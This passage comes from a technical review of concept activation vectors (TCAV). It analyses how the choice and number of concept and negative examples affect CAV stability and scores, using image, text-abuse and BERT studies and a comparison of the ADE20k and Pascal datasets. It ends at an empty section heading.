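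Wenkmann and Garreau worked out what happens in such reruns as the number of negatives N grows. They measure the variability of a CAV by the sum of the variances of its entries. For a difference-of-means CAV this sum is exactly tr Σ_N/N, so ten times as many negatives reduce it to a tenth. For a CAV from logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, they proved that

√N (v_N − v_∞) → a normal distribution with mean zero

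where v_N is the CAV with N negatives and v_∞ is its limit. The variance therefore falls as 1/N here too. They assume that the CAV settles on some limit and prove how fast it does so.

The limit depends on the concept set. For the difference of means, it is the mean of the chosen concept pictures minus the true mean of the negatives. For logistic regression, the equations for v_∞ depend on the concept set only through its mean activation and size. Two sets of 30 striped pictures with different means thus lead to different limits, however many negatives the analyst adds. In the example, the limit for one set of 30 has an expected cosine similarity of only about 0.61 with δ, and averaging the CAVs from 500 negative sets would estimate that limit very precisely without bringing it closer to δ.

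In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept pictures as random too and reach the matching result. With unlimited negatives, the covariance of the CAV approaches Σ_C/M rather than zero.

Wenkmann and Garreau also measured the decline. For each N from 10 to 300 they computed 50 CAVs with different negatives, and they repeated this ten times. They then fitted a curve of the form a/N + b, in which b is a remainder that does not shrink. For "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" at one layer of ResNet-50, the fitted curves give these variances:

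| Method | N = 10 | N = 300 | Remainder b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The vectors may differ in length between methods, so changes within a row matter more than comparisons between rows. The difference of means follows the 1/N rule closely, but the support vector machine, TCAV's default, hardly does. Its training is random, which presumably adds variation that more negative examples do not remove. Analysts who use the default classifier should therefore check the 1/N rule before relying on it.

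### Experiments that vary the number of concept pictures

Sampling noise from the concept set only becomes visible when someone redraws that set. In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau kept the way they drew negatives fixed and varied M. For each value of M they took random subsets of one pool of concept examples and recomputed the CAV, the concept sensitivities and the TCAV score. They did this for four kinds of data:

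| Data | Model | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ResNet-50 | "striped", "zigzagged", "dotted" |
| Tables | Small network that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 | "female", "male" |
| Text | Film-review classifier based on the language model BERT | Positive, negative and neutral adjectives |
| Images with captions | CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text | The same three textures |

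Larger concept sets generally gave more stable CAVs and concept sensitivities in all four, although the size of the effect depended on the layer and the data. The TCAV scores were less predictable. In the image experiment, their variance fell less smoothly than the CAVs' variance, and in a hidden layer of the income network, the scores could stay noisy as M grew.

The experiment supports the idea that concept pictures contribute noise in the same way as negatives, but it probably understates how much. As M grows, subsets of the same pool share more examples, so part of the agreement between large subsets comes from this overlap. Analysts who each collected their own pictures would not have it.

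Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, recommend a specific number of pictures per concept. They trained CAVs on 20, 40, 60 and 80 pictures per concept for three image classifiers and three object detectors, which are networks that locate objects in a picture. The concepts were stripes, zigzags and dots from Broden for the classifiers, and "head", "torso" and "legs" for the detectors.

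Mikriukov and colleagues measure stability by multiplying the F1 score of the CAV's classifier on held-out pictures by the average cosine similarity between the CAVs from 15 training runs. The F1 score combines the share of concept pictures the classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Stability rose with the number of pictures, but 80 was usually only marginally better than 40 or 60. They recommend at least 40 to 60 pictures when they discuss these results and at least 60 in their conclusion.

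This advice applies to a narrower question than the formula does. The 15 runs differed in their initialization, the classifier's values at the start of training. Mikriukov and colleagues do not state whether they also redrew the concept pictures. If they did, two sets of 80 from the same 100 pictures would still share at least 60. If they did not, the measure includes no sampling noise from the concept set. A layer usually has far more units than there are pictures, so many different boundaries can separate the concept pictures from the others, and the initialization can influence which one the classifier finds.

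The paper's figures suggest that sampling was not the main cause of the differences between runs. In the classifier SqueezeNet, the CAVs from 80 pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.81, depending on the layer. If all of the disagreement came from fresh sampling, the formula would put the similarity for 40 pictures at only 0.60 to 0.68, a substantial drop, yet 40 pictures did nearly as well as 80. A plateau at 60 pictures may therefore show that more pictures no longer helped the training, while two independently collected sets of 60 could still give different CAVs.

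The pictures for the detectors were also not fully independent. Mikriukov and colleagues cut 100 patches per concept from photographs and pasted one to five of them onto random noise to make each picture. If a picture contained three patches on average, 80 pictures would contain 240 patches drawn from only 100 different ones. The formula assumes that the M pictures are independent, but pictures that share patches, scenes or animals add less information than independent ones.

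Mikriukov and colleagues found a larger gain from reducing the number of units by averaging the activations over all positions in the picture, which leaves one number per channel. In ResNet-50 with 80 pictures, this raised the average cosine similarity between runs from 0.62–0.75 to 0.87–0.97, depending on the layer. However, the resulting CAV no longer records where in the picture the concept appears.

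### Borderline inputs and the score plateau

A cosine similarity of 0.35 between two CAVs sounds like a disaster for the TCAV score, but the score may survive it. Because the concept sensitivity is a dot product with the gradient g, only the noise along g affects it:

S(x) = g · δ + g · e, with variance gᵀ (Σ_C/M + Σ_N/N) g

Noise in the other directions lowers the cosine similarity without affecting the sensitivity. The sign of S(x) is stable if g · δ is much larger than the typical size of g · e. Otherwise the input is borderline, and the noise often flips the sign.

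Extend the invented example to a layer of 10,000 units with equal noise in every direction, normally distributed. The share of fresh draws in which an input has a positive sensitivity then depends on how well its gradient aligns with δ:

| Cosine similarity of gradient and δ | 30 concept pictures | 300 concept pictures | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
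| 0.01 | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two columns use 300 negatives. The first input's sensitivity keeps its sign even though the CAVs agree at only 0.35. The second input's sign is borderline with 30 concept pictures and much less so with 300. The third input has no true sensitivity, so its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative however many examples the analyst collects. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an input whose gradient lies along a noisy direction needs more examples than this table suggests.

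This explains why TCAV scores settle less reliably than CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau found that as they added negatives, the variance of the score often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute the plateau largely to borderline inputs, whose sign changes do not cancel out across a class because a single CAV determines all their signs. Suppose that 20 of 100 zebra pictures have exactly zero sensitivity. If their signs flipped independently, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If all 20 had the same gradient up to a positive factor, their signs would flip together and the standard deviation would be 0.1.

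The height of the plateau varies widely. According to the fitted curves for logistic regression, the standard deviation of the score levels off at about 0.04 in one layer of ResNet-50 and about 0.15 in one layer of the film-review classifier. For the income network with a support vector machine, it levels off at about 0.27 for "female" and 0.28 for "male" in the first layer. A score between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a single TCAV score from that layer is nearly useless.

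Some of the variation in the scores seems to come from CAVs that never fully stabilized, so borderline inputs are probably not the whole explanation. In the ResNet-50 layer, the plateau is lowest for the difference of means, at about 0.02, and highest for the support vector machine, at about 0.06. The variance remaining in the CAVs follows the same order.

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that an analyst with a fixed supply of negatives should put as many as possible into one difference-of-means CAV to get a stable direction. To get a stable score, the analyst should instead divide them among several runs and average the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. With a fixed concept set, however, this average converges to the score for that set.

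Schnoor and colleagues argue in *α-TCAV* against dividing the examples among runs at all, because each run then has fewer examples and a noisier CAV, which pushes the average score towards 0.5. If an input's sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when one CAV uses all the examples, its sign is positive in about 98% of draws. If the analyst instead splits both the concept pictures and the negatives into ten batches, each batch gives a positive sign only about 74% of the time. They recommend using all the examples for one CAV and replacing the sign count with a smooth score. Averaging over runs reduces the variance of the standard score, but it also makes a weak effect look weaker than it is.

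### More examples of the wrong kind

The formula measures how well two draws from the same sources agree, not whether the direction represents the intended concept. If half of |δ|² = 4 comes from stripes and half from other attributes of the source, such as fur, in a perpendicular direction, the expected cosine similarity between the CAV and the pure stripes direction is √2 divided by the CAV's length.

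| Concept pictures | Negatives | Similarity of two fresh draws | Similarity to the stripes direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 300 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1 | 0.71 |

Two analysts with unlimited pictures would agree perfectly on a direction 45 degrees away from stripes. Wenkmann and Garreau likewise warn, about their own experiment with M, that a larger concept set can still represent the intended concept badly.

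An experiment in *α-TCAV* shows this with real data. Schnoor and colleagues used bird photographs labeled by species and visual attributes. They built difference-of-means CAVs for ten attributes from 40, 160 and 400 examples in total, redrew the examples 250 times for each setting, and tested ten species. Some attributes are much more common in certain species, so a CAV for an attribute can partly represent those species. To measure this, the researchers computed two reference directions from separate pictures. One was the difference between all pictures with the attribute and all pictures without it. The other took this difference within each species and then averaged over the species, which reduces the influence of species.

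The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N, where N here is the total number of examples. The variance of the scores also fell, but generally more slowly. For some of the smooth scores, the error relative to the species-balanced reference rose modestly as the number of examples grew. Schnoor and colleagues explain that as the noise fell, the systematic difference between the two directions became more visible. The two references also gave considerably different shares of positive sensitivities for some attributes and species, and collecting more examples in the same way would not close that gap.

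Astolfi and colleagues got stable but misplaced CAVs from generated pictures, which fits this pattern because pictures that resemble one another have a small tr Σ_C.

Pfau and colleagues suggest two rules for choosing a concept set, which address different errors. The first is to take the same number of pictures from each of the network's classes for every concept, for instance for each of several colours. Class features then tend to cancel out, which makes the set more representative. The second is for an analyst with several candidate sets, who would choose the one for which CAVs trained on shuffled labels give the least variable scores. This makes a real effect easier to detect, but the rule could select a uniform set from an unusual source.

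Using more sources can reduce the second error. Suppose the mean activation for "striped" varies between sources, with a covariance whose trace is 4. If an analyst picks K sources at random and divides M pictures equally among them, the noise includes a term 4/K, which more pictures per source do not reduce. With |δ|² = 4 and tr Σ_C = 200 as before, and unlimited negatives, two analysts who each use 300 pictures from one randomly chosen source can expect a cosine similarity of 0.46. Unlimited pictures from one source raise this only to 0.5, the same as 60 pictures divided among six sources. Any bias that all the sources share, such as a preference for photogenic zebras, remains in both cases.

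## Concepts defined by words and sentences

TCAV needs only activations and gradients, so it also works on text classifiers. The concept set is then a list of words or short sentences, and the negative set is other text, such as random tweets or film reviews. An analyst can write the examples from scratch, which gives more control over side attributes than searching for photographs, though written examples still have side attributes of their own.

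### From a word list to a direction

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes one vector of activations per token, so the number of vectors depends on the length of the text. The linear classifier behind a CAV needs a single vector of fixed length for each example. Analysts can get one by pooling, which usually means averaging the vectors over all tokens, or by taking the vector at one token. The language models BERT and RoBERTa add a special token at the start of every text, and classifiers built on them usually use that token's activations. In models that generate text token by token, only the last token's activations can depend on the whole text, so analysts usually use those.

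Averaging token vectors gives each token less weight in a longer text. In "They are terrible." the adjective is one of four tokens, so its vector makes up a quarter of the average, as does the full stop's. In a 200-token review, the same adjective makes up half a percent. If the concept set contains short phrases and the negative set contains whole reviews, the CAV will partly represent the difference between a phrase and a review.

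The standard example for text is a list of positive adjectives, tested on a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, which have positive or negative labels. Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, includes such a list in its tutorial *TCAV NLP*. The network there is a small convolutional one that takes seven tokens. The positive examples consist of one or two words among dots, with the words in varying positions so that the CAV does not depend on the place. The negatives, which the tutorial calls "neutral", are random fragments of poems. The two lists differ in much more than sentiment:

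| Attribute | "Positive adjectives" | "Neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | mostly dots | almost none |
| Words per example | one or two | usually five to seven |
| Register | everyday, such as "so good" | literary, such as "conquered fame" |
| Words outside the network's vocabulary | none in ten printed examples | in six of ten printed examples |
| Topic | none | war, fame, truth |

A classifier could separate these lists perfectly by counting dots. The positive list also contains poor examples of the concept: "love it" has no adjective, and "grotesque" and "antic" look like thesaurus synonyms of "fantastic". In Captum's repeat of the test with five neutral sets, positive sentences score consistently high, but all five sets come from the poems, so every run has the same differences in punctuation and register. Each score is also computed from only three input sentences, so it can only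 be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The tutorial is only a demonstration, but researchers have used the same design. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) contrasted 90 sentences containing positive adjectives with 90 sentences from poems, again for a small IMDB classifier. They checked that the poem sentences contained no positive adjectives. Their concept classifier reached 87% accuracy on 60 held-out sentences, which they took as a sign that the network encodes the concept. If the held-out sentences came from the same two sources, a classifier that had only learned to recognise verse would also have done well.

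A better control is a list of neutral adjectives in the same format. Wenkmann and Garreau included a neutral list in their text experiments, but they contrasted every list with random texts. An analyst could instead use the neutral list as the negative set for the positive one, which gives a relative CAV. If this CAV is computed as a difference of means, the length and punctuation that the lists share cancel out. Differences between the words themselves remain. If the positive adjectives are more common in English than the neutral ones, the CAV will still reflect word frequency, however long the lists are.

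### Explicit and implicit abuse

The most developed use of TCAV on text concerns classifiers that detect abusive language. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) studied why classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic missed much of the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. They distinguished explicit abuse, which contains insults or profanity that anyone would recognise, from implicit abuse, which a reader can understand only with some knowledge of the pandemic, such as a tweet insisting that the disease be named after Wuhan.

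They chose 100 tweets by hand for each concept. The tweets came from two collections about the pandemic, East-Asian Prejudice and COVID-HATE. For implicit abuse they made two separate concept sets, one from each collection, to see whether the source mattered. Each CAV was the average start-token activation of five randomly chosen tweets, and they computed 1,000 CAVs per concept. They computed the TCAV scores over 2,000 random tweets instead of texts from the "abusive" class. These are the average scores for three RoBERTa classifiers:

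| Training data of the classifier | Explicit abuse | Implicit abuse, from East-Asian Prejudice | Implicit abuse, from COVID-HATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| General Twitter abuse | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Only the CAV differs between the scores in a row, so explicit and implicit abuse clearly gave different directions. The scores also agree with the classifiers' performance. The Wikipedia classifier had an AUC of 0.74 on COVID-HATE, where most abuse is explicit, but only 0.64 on East-Asian Prejudice, where most is implicit.

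The score also depended on the source of the implicit tweets. For the Wikipedia classifier, it was 0.00 with one set and 0.32 with the other, although both sets had the same label and annotation rule. The standard deviation of the 0.32 score was 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.47 for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean, so most individual CAVs must have scored near 0 or near 1. Roughly a third of the draws of five tweets would have led an analyst to conclude that the classifier associates implicit abuse with its "abusive" label, and the rest would have led to the opposite conclusion.

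These CAVs have no negative set. Nejadgholi and colleagues first trained linear classifiers against random texts, as in standard TCAV, but the choice of random texts affected the results so much that they were not reproducible. Averaging the concept examples alone was more stable, but it changes what the score means. In the decomposition into attributes, the activation a that all texts share no longer cancels:

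S(x) = g · a + Σ_j p_j (g · d_j)

Here g is the gradient for input x, and p_j is the share of concept examples with attribute j. If g · a is strongly negative, the sensitivity is negative unless the attributes of the concept set make a large enough positive contribution. This would explain why random tweets, which should score around 0.5 in standard TCAV, scored 0.00 here. A score of 0 in these studies therefore means that a concept did not reach a threshold, and is not evidence that the concept makes the model less likely to label a text "abusive".

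Nejadgholi and colleagues used this sensitivity to single examples. They averaged a new tweet with two explicitly abusive ones and computed the TCAV score of the result. The score stays near 1 if the new tweet is explicit and tends to drop if it is implicit. Adding the 3,000 lowest-scoring tweets from the East-Asian Prejudice training data to the Wikipedia classifier's training data raised the classifier's AUC on the East-Asian Prejudice test set from 0.64 to 0.81. Adding 4,000 tweets chosen for the classifier's low confidence raised the AUC only to 0.69.

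### Sentences built from templates

A concept defined by hand-picked tweets also reflects their topics and tone. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) avoided this by inserting adjectives into the template "They are …". They used a lexicon in which people had rated words from negative to positive, divided the ratings into five ranges, and chose the 100 most frequent adjectives in each range that were suitable for describing people. The full lexicon gave similar results, which suggests that word frequency did not matter much.

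The network was a RoBERTa classifier trained on 1.8 million public comments. For its "toxicity" output, the average score was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones, and 0 for neutral, positive and very positive ones. Nejadgholi and colleagues concluded from the zeros that the classifier does not react to the template itself. The zeros do show that the template is not enough to produce a positive sensitivity, but these CAVs are again plain averages, so the template could still help take the very negative adjectives over the threshold.

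Nejadgholi and colleagues then replaced the subject "They" with the names of groups. With neutral adjectives, the "toxicity" scores were high for every group except women and disabled people. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, they stayed high even with very positive adjectives. With disabled people as the subject, the classifier was no longer sensitive to negative adjectives. The subject of the sentence is a side attribute of a sentiment concept, but in this classifier it could outweigh the sentiment. An analyst who collected "negative sentiment" examples from tweets about minorities would have measured the effects of sentiment and group together. They tested only one grammatical construction, so the results might differ for sentiment expressed in other ways.

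The later *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023), by Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, went back to training linear classifiers against random tweets. The researchers compared three abuse classifiers, using as the concept descriptions of a protected group with words of disgust or anger. When random tweets served as the concept set, the average score was 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a single CAV from random tweets could easily score near 0 or near 1. The random tweets also don't follow the template used for the concept examples, so a significant difference between the two sets' scores may be partly due to sentence form.

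For one of the three classifiers, trained on the Civil Comments collection, the score was 0.67 with protected groups as the subject. With "They" as the subject, it was 0.48 for disgust and 0.26 for anger. The researchers also changed the word lists to separate the two emotions, so the change of subject may not explain the whole drop.

Nejadgholi and colleagues' comparison between classifiers is more convincing because they checked it against the classifiers' behaviour. They added a score that averages the size of the positive sensitivities. The classifier TweetEval had the highest score, 0.15 against 0.05 and 0.04 for the others, and was also the worst at telling hateful sentences from ones that quote hateful words to condemn them. The researchers advise using these scores to compare classifiers, not as absolute measures of a single classifier.

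### The interpretability illusion for BERT

An analyst could sort other sentences along a text CAV to see what it represents, as Kim and colleagues did with pictures. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that what it appears to represent can depend on which sentences the analyst sorts. They computed BERT's final-layer activations at the start token for 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. For a given neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

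Neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs in the Quora collection, sentences beginning with a date in the question-answering passages, and descriptions of characters taking out or picking up objects in the novels. Each collection on its own suggested a clear meaning for the neuron. Across the four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

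Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of those drawn at random. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, stresses the result for random directions. A convincing description of a direction's top sentences is no evidence that the direction has a special role in the model, because random directions yield patterns about as often as neurons do.

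Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on human judgment. They took 915 tokens that were common in all four collections, divided each collection's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Chance would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron-token pairs. In a single collection, 23–30% of pairs had a trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four, so about one in fourteen of the trends found in a single collection appeared in all of them. Chance would almost never produce a trend in all four, so a few directions do seem to have a consistent meaning across collections.

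The researchers attribute the illusion partly to the collections, which occupy separate regions of the activation space that a linear classifier could tell apart with high accuracy. A direction may track a concept in one region but not in another, and they call such a concept a dataset-level concept. Sentences with similar content also lie close together, so the top sentences of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

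### Newer language models

The illusion comes from a 2021 study of an older model, but similar results have appeared for much larger ones. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer to a question was correct. They trained a separate classifier for each of seven question collections, covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of classifier directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and classifiers usually worked poorly on other collections. The exceptions were similar collections, such as two sets of trivia-style questions whose directions had a similarity above 0.7. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, the questions clustered more by collection than by whether the answer was correct.

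"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for many of these pairs. In the model's 3,584-dimensional layers, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.4 is a substantial overlap. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed difference-of-means directions for correct answers to school science questions, biology questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. In two small models, the similarities between these directions were much smaller, all below 0.15 in absolute value, while a third model showed partial alignment.

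They also found that the negatives determine what such a direction represents. Contrasting correct answers with no answer gave a direction that was very consistent from question to question, but it mostly represented the presence of an answer. In Gemma-2-2B, it picked the right option for only 27.6% of the science questions. Contrasting correct answers with wrong ones gave a less consistent direction, but it picked the right option 66.5% of the time.

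Classifiers for some concepts transfer much better to other datasets. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), classifiers that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences also worked on other datasets and grammatical phenomena, although accuracy averaged 7–14% higher within the same phenomenon. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a classifier for the direction of cause and effect, trained on 160 questions about real things, scored 0.84–0.91 on questions about invented things from another dataset. Grammar and causal direction may depend less on a text's topic than the correctness of an answer does, but these studies differ in too many ways to settle whether this is true.

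The newer experiments show that directions can depend on the text collection, but none computes a TCAV score for a class, so they don't show how often an explanation would change. The direct evidence on scores comes mainly from the abuse studies, and their one controlled comparison of sources covers a single concept, with 100 tweets from each source. The image evidence includes a comparison of sources across dozens of concepts and tests on synthetic pictures with known class rules. Researchers could run a similar test on text by using templates to generate sentences whose labels depend on known words. They could train a classifier on these sentences, then test whether word lists, templates and collected sentences all recover the same concepts.

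## The same concept learned from two datasets

The abuse studies compared two sources of examples for a single concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared two labelled photograph datasets across 32 concepts. They used each dataset to explain the same image classifier with the same methods, then compared the two CAVs for each concept.

### One network and two collections

The network is a ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier trained on the Places365 dataset to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "corn field". Because the classes are scenes, not objects, Ramaswamy and colleagues took examples of objects from two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). They randomly split each collection, using 60% of the images to learn the explanations (about 11,840 from ADE20k and 6,060 from Pascal), 20% to tune them and 20% to measure the results.

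Each CAV came from a logistic regression classifier trained to predict the concept's label from the activations of the penultimate layer, which comes just before the scene scores and has 512 units in a ResNet18. Ramaswamy and colleagues limited overfitting with a penalty on large weights and chose its strength by the AUC on the tuning images.

This procedure differs from the usual way of applying TCAV. The concept set for "ceiling" contains every training image in which annotators marked a ceiling, however little of it is visible, and the negative set contains all the other training images from the same dataset. Replacing ADE20k with Pascal therefore changes both sets. An analyst collecting 30 pictures by hand would choose ones that show the concept prominently, so a CAV trained on whole scenes probably reflects more of the concept's surroundings.

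The rule for selecting the 32 concepts must have been a base rate above 1% in each dataset, as Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote in their 2022 preprint. The published paper's wording, "in both datasets combined", could also mean the rate after merging the two datasets. But "dog" would then qualify, because it occurs in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, or 4.4% of the merged collection, and it isn't among the 32.

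### Accurate classifiers with unlike directions

The classifiers from both collections ranked images well. The mean AUC over the 32 concepts was 0.920 for ADE20k and 0.881 for Pascal. The two CAVs for the same concept nevertheless had little in common, as these examples from the appendix show:

| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
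| Person | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.253 |
| Floor | 0.974 | 0.921 | 0.208 |
| Sky | 0.989 | 0.798 | 0.104 |
| Road | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.041 |
| Chair | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 0.959 | 0.912 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.087 |

The CAVs learned from the two datasets were most similar for "ceiling" and least similar for "rock". A high AUC in both datasets did not ensure similar CAVs. For example, "road" and "sofa" had AUCs above 0.9 in both, but each concept's two CAVs were almost perpendicular.

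Ramaswamy and colleagues give the average similarity as 0.078 in the main text and 0.087 in the table beside it. The 32 values in the appendix have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the average given in the text is the median.

Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space have a 95% chance of a cosine similarity within about 0.088 of zero. Eighteen of the 32 concepts have similarities in this range, so the two CAVs for any one of these concepts are hard to tell from unrelated directions. The CAVs do agree slightly overall, because 29 of the 32 similarities are positive and random directions would give about 16.

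A simple model gives an idea of how small the agreement is. Suppose that each CAV is the sum of a part s that both collections share and a part that is specific to one collection. If the specific parts are equally long and perpendicular to s and to each other, then

cos = |s|² / (|s|² + |a|²)

where a is the specific part of either CAV. A similarity of 0.087 means that the specific part is about 3.2 times as long as the shared part. For "ceiling", it is about 1.7 times as long.

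Besides any side attributes, the specific part includes sampling noise and any peculiarities of the trained classifier. A concept that barely passed the 1% rule had only about 60 concept images in the Pascal training split, far fewer than the 512 units, so many different boundaries could separate these images from the rest. Splitting ADE20k in half and comparing the two CAVs for each concept would have shown how much CAVs from a single collection disagree, but Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report this comparison. Noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement for "chair", which had about 1,980 concept images in one training split and 820 in the other.

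### Changes in scene explanations and neuron labels

TCAV was not the only method whose results changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression that predicts the network's scene from the concept labels of an image, without using the activations. An L1 penalty, which sets the weights of less useful concepts to zero, kept the explanations short. These are the concepts with the largest weights for five of the ten scenes they picked at random:

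| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
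| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

The hockey arena is an extreme case. Eight of the ten scenes had at least one concept in both explanations, often the most obvious one, such as the bed in a bedroom. The less obvious concepts changed almost completely. Some of this change would probably happen within a single collection too, because an L1 penalty tends to keep one of several concepts that occur together and drop the others, and a small change in the data can change which one is kept.

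The other method was Network Dissection (NetDissect), which labels individual neurons instead of directions. It compares the image regions that activate a neuron with the regions that annotators marked for each concept. The score is the intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by their combined area. The neuron gets the label of the best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04. The two datasets gave neuron 9 similar labels, "plant" with ADE20k and "potted plant" with Pascal, but neuron 239 was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

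Of the 123 neurons that received labels from both collections, Ramaswamy and colleagues count 60 with very different labels in the main text and 69 in the appendix. According to the appendix, 7 of the 69 respond strongly to both of their labels. Excluding those leaves 62, which may explain most of the gap. The rest may be a matter of judgment, since the 69 include two neurons labelled "car" with one collection and "bus" with the other. The larger count is easier to check because the appendix names every neuron. By either count, about half of the neurons received very different labels.

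Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether these neurons each respond to two things, which is common in neural networks. They concluded that most do not, because the label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 in the other. This check is weaker than it looks because the collections name some objects differently. ADE20k has "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" where Pascal has "bus", "airplane" and "train". For 20 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label was one of these three or "potted plant", and it always scored zero in ADE20k, presumably because ADE20k has no regions with that name. The two neurons labelled "car" and "bus" might respond to cars and buses in both collections.

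Resampling a single collection would not reveal such changes. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) resampled one probe dataset 100 times, with replacement, and relabelled the neurons of a ResNet-50 each time. NetDissect's labels were more stable than those of CLIP-Dissect, which takes its labels from a model trained on images and text. They also give a lower bound on the probability that a set of frequent labels contains the best one. This guarantee assumes that the images are drawn at random from one distribution, so it does not extend to a different collection.

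### Base rates and the content of the images

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the two datasets have different distributions. They give base rates as examples, such as 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k for "dog". Their hypothesis is convincing for the regression on concept labels. The ADE20k training split contains only about 60 images with a dog, so "dog" is unlikely to get a weight for any scene. The Pascal split contains about 730, and some of them probably show dogs in fields that the network mistook for corn fields.

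For a CAV, the base rate of the concept itself should matter much less. Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds that an image contains the concept c. By Bayes' rule, these log odds are

log [P(c | x) / P(not c | x)] = log [p(x | c) / p(x | not c)] + log [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the base rate and x stands for the activations of an image. The first term on the right describes how images with the concept differ from images without it. The base rate occurs only in the second term, which is the same for every image. If dogs became rarer but looked the same and appeared in the same surroundings, the classifier's constant b would change and its weights w would not. A fall from 12.0% to 0.5% would lower b by about 3.3.

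This holds exactly only if the log odds really are linear in the activations and the classifier has unlimited data and no penalty. With real data, a rare concept gives a noisier CAV, and the penalty affects the weights more because there is less evidence to outweigh it. A low base rate also makes the AUC less certain. Yan and colleagues bound the error of a measured AUC with probability 1 − δ by

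√( ln(2/δ) / (2π(1 − π)n) )

where n is the number of images. With the roughly 2,020 images in the Pascal test split and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.09 for "chair" and 0.30 for a concept with a base rate of 1%. The actual error is usually much smaller than such a worst-case bound, but the AUCs of the rarest concepts deserve less trust than the others.

The published similarities do not follow the base rates either. "Chair" has similar base rates in the two datasets (16.7% of ADE20k images and 13.5% of Pascal images), but its two CAVs have a similarity of only 0.034. Ramaswamy and colleagues name "wall", "floor" and "pole" among the concepts with very different base rates, yet "floor" (0.208) and "pole" (0.059) have higher similarities than "chair", and only "wall" (0.027) has a lower one. Four concepts are too few to settle how base rates affect similarity, but a concept's two CAVs can clearly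 be dissimilar without a large difference in its base rates.

A better candidate is what else appears in the concept images, because the CAV also picks up any attribute that is more common in them than in the negatives. If chairs in one dataset mostly stand at tables and chairs in the other mostly have people on them, the first "chair" CAV will include tables and the second will include people. A few example images in the appendix suggest differences of this kind, but they are not a measurement. Pascal images that the network classifies as bedrooms tend to show a person or animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while the ADE20k ones show whole bedrooms. "Tree farm" images contain people in Pascal but not in ADE20k.

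### A second pair of collections

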